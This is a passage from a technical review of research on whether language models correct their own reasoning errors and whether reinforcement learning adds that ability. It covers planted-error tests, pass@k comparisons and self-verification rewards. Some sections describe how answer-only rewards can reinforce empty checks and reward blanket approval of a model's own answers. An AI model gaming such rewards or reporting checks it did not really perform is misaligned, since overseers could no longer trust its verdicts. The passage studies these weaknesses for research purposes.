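Here $e$ is the share of answers in which the model acknowledges an error after "Wait,", $a_{\text{told}}$ is the accuracy when the prompt includes an admission of the mistake, and $a_{\text{none}}$ is the share of questions that the model solves without mentioning an error when the prompt adds nothing. For example, if $e$ is 40%, $a_{\text{told}}$ is 50% and $a_{\text{none}}$ is 10%, the model gets 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% of questions right.

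The formula implies that a model that acknowledges an error after "Wait," does about as well as one that has been told about the error. Much of the difficulty with these planted errors was therefore in detecting them. "Wait," helps with detection, so accuracy measured with it overstates how accurate the model would be without it.

The researchers found further support for this when they compared the probabilities the models assigned to a right and a wrong final answer after misleading reasoning. The models consistently assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer, which agreed with that reasoning. The difference shrank during pre-training and almost disappeared in some checkpoints of the largest model, but even there the right answer did not become more probable than the wrong one.

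### How often it happens unprompted

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found reflection in about 0.6% of the ordinary answers that a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave to 500 competition mathematics problems. In the example they print, the model writes that it will "reconsider" how two kinds of sequence are related, but its final answer is wrong (2 instead of 504).

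Zhu and colleagues then gave the base model part of a reasoning model's solution, cut off just before the word "wait". The base model reflected in 18.6% of cases. They take this as evidence of a hidden ability that pre-training had created. The result shows at least that context has a large effect on how often the base model reflects. But a base model continues text in the style it is given, and "wait" is a likely next word in a reasoning model's informal style, whether or not there is an error. The experiment also did not measure whether the base model corrected any errors.

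The reasoning model in this comparison reflected in almost every answer, but it had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions through SFT, not through RL of its own. Comparing it with the base model therefore doesn't measure what RL adds.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reported the reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base mentioned earlier. It tested several base models on 500 mathematics questions. In one answer, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The researchers found a fair amount of such text in the base model's answers and more in R1-Zero's, so RL made an existing behavior more frequent.

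They counted a question if any of its eight answers contained reflection, so a habit that appeared in a small share of answers could still lead them to count a much larger share of questions. They tried to exclude false positives by requiring both a keyword and a judgement by GPT-4o-mini, since either test can be wrong alone. For example, the phrase "check again" appeared in a solution that consisted only of trying one number after another.

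*Inherited, Not Invented* shows that a language model can badly misjudge how often models revise their reasoning. Human experts and two language models acting as judges looked for revisions in 60 sentences written by the Olmo 3 base model and by a version trained with RL. After the sentences were weighted to represent each model's output, the experts' labels put revisions in 1.3% of the base model's sentences, while one judge's labels put them in 26%. That judge's labels also indicated that RL had made revisions rarer, whereas the experts' labels showed the opposite. The other judge's results were close to the experts'. Studies that rely on a single language model to count reflection may therefore greatly overstate how much of it was present before RL.

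Longer answers are not reliable evidence of more checking either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that standard GRPO divides an answer's effect on the weights by the answer's length. A long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which can encourage long wrong answers. When the researchers removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall. This effect could explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers.

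### Recovery in chat models

The tests of unprompted reflection mostly measure what models write, not whether they recover from errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured recovery without adding "Wait,". Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, such as a moved decimal point or division in place of multiplication. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it.

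The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved, first normally and then with an error inserted. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, while the other five had no training in long reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K, normal → with error | MATH-500, normal → with error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% → 10.8% | 59.0% → 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% → 9.3% | 45.4% → 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% → 12.1% | 57.8% → 25.4% |
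| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% → 66.4% | 85.5% → 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% → 43.1% | 75.0% → 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% → 41.8% | 85.1% → 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% → 89.3% | 91.9% → 90.0% |

The two largest models without reasoning training recovered from inserted errors fairly often, and sometimes pointed them out. In one problem, the inserted error set a worker's overtime pay at 1.5 times her normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B pointed out that the rate in the question was 1.2 times and recalculated. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that strong models already have.

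That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that the ability came from pre-training, because the five models are chat models that had also gone through later stages of training. Inserted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, particularly when an inserted error contradicts the question.

DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely, so its later training may have made it much more reliable, though it is also by far the largest model in the table. QwQ solved 66.4% of GSM8K problems when the altered opening was its own, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. It seems to have learned to correct itself mainly within its own style of reasoning.

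### Reasoning traces in the training text

A base model may also have learned to correct itself from the output of reasoning models, in mid-training data or on the web. In that case, its self-correction before RL could have originated in another model's RL.

*Inherited, Not Invented* tracks how often Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter model writes the word "wait" at different stages of training. On mathematics problems, the model wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of the first stage and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included thinking traces. Some of that hundredfold increase may have come from the model starting to write real solutions, because it solved almost none of the problems before mid-training and 36% afterwards. But the finished seven-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 2 wrote the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. Four recent Qwen3.5 base models wrote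 it between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens.

The same paper includes a test with correct solutions for comparison, which Essential AI's test lacked. The researchers gave the Olmo 3 base model partly finished solutions, some with an arithmetic error and some without, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. It appeared after 47% of the solutions with an error and 20% of the correct ones. After RL, the figures were 74% and 25%. The base model could therefore detect some planted errors unprompted before any RL of its own, and RL improved its detection. But the base model had already seen thinking traces in mid-training, and the test did not check whether the model corrected the errors.

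The confound is much smaller for Shah and colleagues' checkpoints, which were taken before mid-training. The researchers describe the training text as ordinary web data, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models came out in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary text therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn to recover from some errors when prompted, even if it seldom teaches the model to write "wait" unprompted.

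It is harder to tell whether a model saw examples of reflection in pre-training when its training data are secret. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that Qwen2.5 base models answered every question when given no instructions or special format, and suggests that their pre-training may have included questions joined to answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the models tested to answer a bare question. This suggests that it had seen less text of that kind, but it may still have seen examples of reflection.

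Testing early checkpoints of MAI-Thinking-1 with both correct and incorrect solutions would show whether Shah and colleagues' findings hold for a recent model with much less exposure to reasoning traces. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text and chose not to use synthetic data, although some unlabelled AI output from web pages may remain.

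### Essential AI's own model

In December 2025, Essential AI released Rnj-1 as two eight-billion-parameter models, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. According to The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model*, the company concentrated on better pre-training rather than on later methods such as RL. Rnj-1 scored 20.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. In the company's own testing, the similarly sized Qwen 3 8B scored 4.5 with its reasoning mode off.

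The result shows that a small model can do well at programming for its size when its developers put most of their effort into pre-training. It does not show that pre-training taught the model to correct itself, because the score counts solved problems, not repaired errors. The comparison also provides little evidence about RL, since Qwen 3 ran without its reasoning mode and the two models differ in their data and design. A better comparison would train copies of the Rnj-1 base model with different amounts of RL and measure how many errors each copy fixed and introduced.

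Outside researchers could try this, because Essential AI has published the model's weights. But as The Rundown AI notes, the company has not released the full training data. If the base model did correct itself, outsiders could not check whether it learned this from ordinary text or from reasoning traces.

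## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

Base models correct some errors before any RL. RL could make those corrections more frequent, or teach corrections that the base model could not have made. Researchers have mostly studied this question for problem-solving in general, by giving the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves as many problems as the RL-trained model, RL has probably only made existing solutions more likely.

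### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with RL-trained versions, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

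The two models also solved largely the same problems. A seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, an RL-trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but also makes it lose some of them. On the two problems they checked, the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers. A model of the same size, trained by SFT to imitate DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so the base model's limit was not due to its size.

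How far the RL-trained model falls behind the base model depends on how long it trains. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, tested on 821 new ones.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
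| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the model had more than doubled its accuracy on new problems and lost less than one point of pass@256. Three of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. Most of the loss in pass@256 came after step 150. By step 450, at 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new ones. The later loss may therefore come largely from too much training on too few problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also favours this explanation.

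### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each try, so with 1,024 tries it would "solve" a problem 64% of the time. Language models guess much better than chance, because even faulty reasoning tends to produce plausible numbers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models appear to catch up because pass@k counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point away from the origin, contradicting the problem. It still arrived at the right answer, 480.

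Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. A smaller reasoning model judged each solution three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed clearly ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. On two easier problem sets, the base model soon found sound solutions too, and the advantage was much less clear. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement.

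The judge's standard may favour the RL-trained model. Its instructions listed missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a terse but valid solution could fail. Yue and colleagues had already checked some solutions by hand for lucky guesses. Among the hardest school word problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. Among the hardest AIME problems it solved, five of six did, with one unclear case left out. They also found the same overtaking in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. But the programming comparison used models that had already been through SFT, so it does not show what a base model can do.

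Hand-checking has its own difficulties, as shown by a base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of the items listed. The model sets up a valid equation but adds four numbers incorrectly, getting 1,717 instead of 2,024, which leads to a negative number of residents. It writes that this is impossible and starts again. The second attempt ends with 900 = 1,924, and the model again flags an error. In the third, it writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and it gives the right answer, 73.

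This base model noticed twice, without being prompted, that its result was impossible, which is good evidence that it could detect errors before RL. But it never found the faulty sum. Its response would count as a successful recovery if graded only on the final answer, and as a failure if every step were strictly checked.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that RL favours sound reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Let $p_c$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. For a large group of samples whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average GRPO advantage of a sound solution approaches

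$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

When $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the average advantage is positive for sound solutions and negative for unsound ones. Suppose 20% of solutions are sound, and sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time ($\alpha = 0.9$) and unsound reasoning 10% of the time ($\beta = 0.1$). The average advantages are then about +1.46 and −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

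An unsound solution that gives the right answer still gets the same advantage as a sound one. In the researchers' training run, the model soon answered most of the easier training problems correctly, but after 180 steps a substantial share of its correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. The argument also requires some sound solutions to begin with, because if $p_c$ is zero there are none to reinforce. The theorem is therefore compatible with the view that RL only amplifies what the base model can already do.

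### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can learn to solve new problems during RL and still solve fewer in total at high $k$, if it loses more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* followed individual problems during training. Under ordinary RL, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

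Some apparent new abilities can be luck. If a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test. Even after failing them all, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts, with no further training. A fair count of new abilities has to allow for this, for example by sampling the base model again.

*ProRL* (2025), by a team that included NVIDIA researchers, is the best-known claim that longer RL can give a model abilities its base model lacked. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, prolonged training made some problems solvable that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved. Wen and colleagues report that the *ProRL* team suspected earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before real exploration began, but that the team also acknowledged some loss at high $k$. Longer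 training cannot be enough by itself, since it worsened results in Yue and colleagues' experiment on a narrow set of problems.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *ProRL*, counted the questions on which several models gained or lost a verified success after RL, and found more losses than gains in total. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of eight samples contains no success 92% of the time, so RL may settle on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare right one.

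Ordinary RL has nothing to reinforce when no sample succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems to get past this limit. When RL begins may also matter, since *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to partly pre-trained models raised pass@32 as well as pass@1.

Comparisons at low $k$ cannot show whether RL adds new abilities. *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for information, reports that an RL-trained model did better in two attempts than its starting model did in 16, and presents this as evidence of new abilities. But sharpening alone could produce such a result. In the earlier example of sharpening, where RL raises the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 60%, the trained model would succeed within two attempts 84% of the time, while the original model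 would succeed within 16 attempts only 28% of the time.

### Just beyond the familiar range

Most of these disputes concern models whose pre-training text is secret, so nobody can say which problems were new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. These problems are much like those in iGSM, and their difficulty is again measured by the number of operations. Each one is a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

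A program checks every step as well as the final answer. A step is right only if it uses the right earlier quantities and gets the right value.

The researchers pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. Given up to 128 attempts at each problem, the model could then solve almost all problems of this length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They applied GRPO to copies of this model, training each copy on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

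On problems with up to ten operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems, so RL could do little more than sharpen it. On longer problems, RL training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any in training. When RL used only problems with 17 to 20 operations, the reward hardly rose because the model almost never succeeded.

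Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about their own experiments. The base model can match the RL-trained model on familiar problems, while RL can bring real gains on problems just beyond what pre-training covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing RL problems that the model fails on a single attempt but sometimes solves when given many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

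How much RL added also depended on pre-training. The pre-training problems took two to ten operations, and the RL problems took 11 to 14. The same RL raised pass@128 on the hardest problems the most, by more than 22 points, when about a fifth of the pre-training problems were near the top of their range. Pre-training on more of these produced a better final model, but RL added less.

The models learned to combine familiar operations into longer solutions, not to perform new ones. RL does not always teach even this. *Primitives and Paths* finds that small models can carry out every single step reliably and still not improve under RL if they never produce a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps was enough to make RL effective.

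### A new setting needs a seed

The Interplay study also tested whether a skill learned in one kind of story carries over to another. Pre-training included zoo problems of every length from two to 20 operations, but school problems with only two operations. The researchers varied the share of school problems, then applied RL with equal numbers of both kinds.

When school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the models did not learn to solve long ones through RL. When they made up 1%, the models learned through RL to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. That 1% was 100 million of the 10 billion pre-training tokens and consisted of very simple problems.

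This threshold depends on what the rare examples contain. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pre-training but covered every length. RL then greatly improved the model on school problems, even when all the RL problems were about zoos. When pre-training instead contained 1% two-operation school problems, RL achieved little if school problems made up 0% or 1% of the RL data, but raised pass@128 on them by more than 76 points if they made up 10%.

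By analogy, a small amount of text in which people find and fix errors might be enough for RL to extend the habit to new subjects. But the experiments studied only the transfer of arithmetic between stories, so they don't show how much text a model would need to transfer self-correction between subjects.

### Dividing the computing between mid-training and RL

Developers with a fixed amount of computing have to choose between more mid-training and more RL. To compare the two, Zhang, Neubig and Yue converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Training on a token takes about 6 calculations per parameter. For RL, generating a token takes 2, running the reference model takes another 2, and the update takes 6, for a total of 10. So a token costs 10/6, or 5/3, as much in RL as in mid-training:

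$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N\, r\, L$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, $r$ is the number of answers per problem (six in this study), and $L$ is the length, set at 2,048 tokens. Each problem takes as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training, so 100 RL steps of 1,024 problems take as much as about 2.1 billion tokens. The formula counts every problem and answer at the maximum length, so it probably overstates the compute RL uses.

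Mid-training and RL used problems from the same difficulty range, mostly 11 to 14 operations. On problems in this range, spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1. On harder problems with 15 to 20 operations, 20% mid-training and 80% RL did best, and combining the two stages beat RL alone by up to 10.8 points. With larger budgets, equivalent to at least 8.4 billion tokens, RL alone achieved the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems.

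Imitation thus made the model more reliable on problems like the examples, but exploration was better at extending its abilities beyond them. Mid-training may have the advantage at small budgets because the model needs some partial skill before any of its RL attempts can succeed. With a large budget, RL can apparently build that skill by itself, at least on problems the model already solves occasionally.

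### Rewarding correct steps

Because the program could check every step, the researchers also tested a reward for sound reasoning. Their best-balanced version gave 20% of the weight to the final answer and 80% to the share of required steps that were right:

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{steps}}$$

The new reward gives 0.72 to a solution with nine of ten steps right but a wrong answer, and 0.6 to one that reaches the right answer with only half its steps right. An ordinary outcome reward would give them 0 and 1. The new reward raised pass@1 by four to five points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, and the models made fewer errors in how quantities depended on one another. A stricter rule, which rewarded a right answer only if every step was right, also helped.

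Such a reward addresses the weakness Wen and colleagues found, that RL reinforces flawed reasoning when it happens to give a right answer. But it requires knowing the correct steps in advance, which is rarely possible for ordinary mathematics. It also does not specifically reward correction. The checker ignores steps the answer does not need, so a model gains nothing by noticing and abandoning one.

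### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

The experiments so far compare which problems the models can solve. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues look for the individual choices within an answer that account for the difference in performance. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

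They then let the base model sample the answers token by token, with occasional help from the RL-trained model. Wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the RL-trained model's choice.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice where the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
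| Base model, with the RL-trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Borrowing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of RL's gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). That 4% amounted to about 250 tokens per answer, and each one influences everything the base model writes afterwards. The combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

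The opening word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. The RL-trained model usually begins with it, while the base model's most likely first token was often "Assistant", apparently a continuation of the chat format. Part of what the model learned from RL may therefore have been how to begin an answer. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain.

Most of that later benefit came from the specific tokens the RL-trained model chose. When the base model used its own most probable token at the same positions, accuracy rose only to 14.7%. The base model's uncertainty predicted very well where RL had most changed the model's predictions, but not which token to write there.

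The researchers also tested a more literal form of sharpening, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power. If one answer was twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely. On easier competition problems, this recovered only 18% of RL's gain for the same model, and on AIME it brought no consistent improvement over choosing the most probable token at each step. RL does more than make a model's most likely answers even more likely, because rewards can favour a less likely answer.

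At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The combination solved 67.5%, a statistically clear lead over the RL-trained model but not over the base model. RL's useful choices can evidently work without all of the narrowing that usually accompanies them. However, the combination runs both models at every token, so its success does not show that either model learned to solve those problems alone.

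### What a well-placed "Wait" can do

The trained model wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model did, so reflection could plausibly explain the rest of the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this by inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers according to fixed rules. One rule, which inserted it whenever the model began a new section right after a formula, reduced accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

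Another rule chose "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.3%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL-trained model used the word almost six times per answer and did much better. Some of the 282 answers may have been going wrong before the insertions, since the rule applied only where "Wait" was already fairly likely. But the drop in overall accuracy shows that the insertions also caused errors.

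The researchers also examined 38 successful combined answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Only 2.1% of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were either pause words such as "Wait" or the opening "Alright", while about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Reflection may still have mattered, because a single token can redirect a solution.

In one case, reinforcement learning added an ability the base model lacked. The problem asks for the number of pairs of integers that satisfy an equation. An answer written partly by the base model and partly by the RL-trained model finds one family of 51 pairs and another of 67, and adds them to get 118. The base model would then have started a new section, but the RL-trained model chose "Wait". The check that follows finds that (0, 0) belongs to both families and corrects the total to 117. The base model wrote most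 of this check. It had the skills to find the overlap, but it never reached the right answer in 16 attempts of its own.

The other printed example is the hyperbola problem that Wen and colleagues' base model solved by bad reasoning. In the combined answer, the model places the diagonals along the axes, then writes "Wait, is that necessarily the case?" The doubt is justified, but the model keeps the assumption and answers 959 instead of 480. Pass@k therefore counts this answer as a failure, but it counts the base model's answer as a success even though that answer rests on a false assumption.

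RL seems to make reflection more useful by placing it where the solution needs it, but this helps only if the model can act on the doubt it raises. The researchers suggest that RL may improve a model's ability to notice when its reasoning has gone wrong, though they did not test this directly. One test would be to insert only the RL-trained model's pause words into the base model's reasoning, at the positions where the RL-trained model uses them, and compare the result with inserting pause words equally often at other positions.

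### Correction itself remains untested

None of these experiments measured how many errors RL taught a model to repair. If an RL-trained model solves more problems, it may be correcting more mistakes, making fewer, or starting its answers better. The example solution in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's paper goes straight from the known quantities to the answer and contains no mistake to correct.

Pass@k could also be used to test whether RL adds the ability to correct errors. Researchers would give a base model and its RL-trained version the same unfinished solutions, some containing an error and some correct, and sample many continuations of each. If the base model repaired as many errors as the RL-trained model at high $k$, RL would only have made existing repairs more likely. The correct solutions would show how often each model made correct work wrong. *Inherited, Not Invented* comes closest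 to this experiment, but it tracked the word "wait" rather than repairs.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL improved models' behaviour by changing which outputs they favour, without changing how they internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. This suggests that, in arithmetic, RL taught the models to act differently on information they already had about errors.

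## Does learning to solve problems also teach a model to check answers?

A reward for the final answer reinforces every part of a successful solution, so it can reinforce a check that tests nothing. If a model writes "let me verify this", repeats a line or two and confirms a correct answer, the reward reinforces all of those steps. If it correctly identifies a wrong answer but cannot find the right one, it receives no reward, just as if it had not checked. Even SCoRe's bonus for correcting an answer does not separately reward recognising that the answer was wrong.

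Approving every answer also produces fewer errors as training makes the model more accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time can approve all its own answers and misjudge only one in ten.

### Practice at solving and practice at checking

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two copies of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps with GRPO on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for right answers and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The second copy's training batches contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that approving every solution would earn a reward only half the time.

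The table shows how often each model correctly judged solutions written by another model, and how many problems it solved on average across six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Judged correctly: before | Judged correctly: solving practice | Judged correctly: checking practice | Solved: solving practice | Solved: checking practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
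| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The researchers conclude that learning to check answers teaches a model to solve problems, but not the reverse. The smallest model's results fit well with the claim that learning to solve doesn't teach checking. The largest model's results don't, because solving practice improved its judgement by 4.4 points, almost as much as checking practice did.

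The second half of the claim is more surprising because the models trained to check answers were never rewarded for solving problems. They also wrote much shorter solutions. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens after checking practice, compared with 4,458 after solving practice. One likely reason for the transfer is that checking often involves solving. *S²R* (2025) reports that existing models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore gives them practice at solving too.

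The models' gains over their starting points are less clear. For the smallest model, a majority vote over 32 answers solved 52.2% of MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve problems and 55.2% after training to check answers. For the largest, training to solve problems may have been a weak baseline. The model scored 71% on MATH-500 after that training, but *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported 74% for the same model without extra training. However, the two teams sampled answers differently, and the trained model scored higher on competition problems.

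Chen and colleagues also tested whether better judgement helps a model partway through a solution. They had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and let each model continue. The model that had practised checking reached the right answer much more often than the one that had practised solving, which barely improved on the starting model. This suggests that practice in checking made the model better at correcting mistakes, although in some cases it may have bypassed the faulty lines instead.

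Alternating between the two kinds of practice worked better than solving practice alone at all three sizes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

### One update with a reward for checking

Liu and colleagues' method, RISE, rewards the model for solving problems and checking answers in the same update. One problem in their paper is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. If the model answers 222, an update goes as follows.

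1. A program compares 222 with the known answer, 2220, and gives the solution a score of −0.5. A right answer would earn 1, and an answer outside the required format −1.
2. The program puts the problem and the solution into a new prompt, which explains the three scores and asks which one the solution deserves.
3. The model writes several critiques, each ending in a score.
4. The program compares those scores with the solution's actual score. A critique that ends in −0.5 is right and earns 1. One that ends in 1 is wrong and earns −0.5.
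5. The algorithm updates the model on its solutions and critiques together.

The model is trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. In PPO, a second network predicts the reward, and training makes outputs more likely when their reward is higher than predicted. By default, the model critiques one solution for every eight problems in the batch.

In the paper's example, a model trained only on solving answered 222. It then tried to verify the answer by noting that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6, which shows that 222 is a multiple of 6 but not that it is a multiple of 30. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked both the final zero and the sum of the digits.

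The researchers applied both kinds of RL to Qwen2.5 base models and measured how well each model judged its own answers. These are the results on MATH-500.

| Model size | Solving-only RL: solved | Solving-only RL: own answers judged correctly | RISE: solved | RISE: own answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.3% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 75.9% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 81.0% |
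| 7 billion | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 83.8% |

If a model approved all its answers, its verdicts would be correct as often as its answers. At every size, the models trained only to solve problems judged their answers with an accuracy within 1.4 points of that baseline, so their verdicts were little more useful than automatic approval. The models trained with RISE gave informative verdicts.

MATH-500 is a better test of checking than the paper's larger headline figure, an average over five tests. The smallest model solves about half of MATH-500, so it can't score well by approving every answer or rejecting every answer. Across the five tests, its accuracy at judging its own answers rose from 26.8% with solving-only RL to 74.5% with RISE, but it solved only 24.4% of the problems, so it could have scored about 76% by rejecting everything.

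RISE improved problem solving by about one point or less on average. The share of the largest model's ordinary solutions that contained words such as "verify" or "recheck" rose only slightly, from 5.5% to 6.5%. Solutions with such words were correct more often under RISE than under solving-only RL (33% against 27%), but nearly all of that difference came from one small test on which each model wrote only about 25 of them.

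### Keeping blanket approval from paying

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, also combined the two tasks, using GRPO. They found that a plain reward of 1 for each correct verdict worked badly, because right solutions soon dominated the training data. Their solution was to make the reward depend on how many of the $G$ solutions to a problem were right ($G_c$) and wrong ($G_i$):

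$$\text{approving a right solution earns } \frac{2G_i}{G}, \qquad \text{rejecting a wrong one earns } \frac{2G_c}{G}$$

If six of eight solutions are right, approving a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. A model earns 3 in total whether it approves all eight or rejects all eight. Judging every solution correctly earns 6, so the model has to tell right solutions from wrong ones to do well.

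After this training, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 83.6% of MATH-500, compared with 81.4% after solving-only RL. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 43.0% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.7%. The larger model judged 87.2% of its MATH-500 solutions correctly, up from 73.2% for the base model, but approving every solution would have scored about 84%. If the model gave a verdict on nearly every solution, the published scores imply that it approved almost all the right ones but rejected only about a quarter of the wrong ones. The paper does not test the solving-only model's judgement, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding verdicts.

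Even so, the verdicts were somewhat useful. The smaller model solved 57.7% of the AIME problems when the researchers used its verdicts to weight a vote over 16 answers, compared with 52.0% with an ordinary majority vote.

### A better solver and a worse detector

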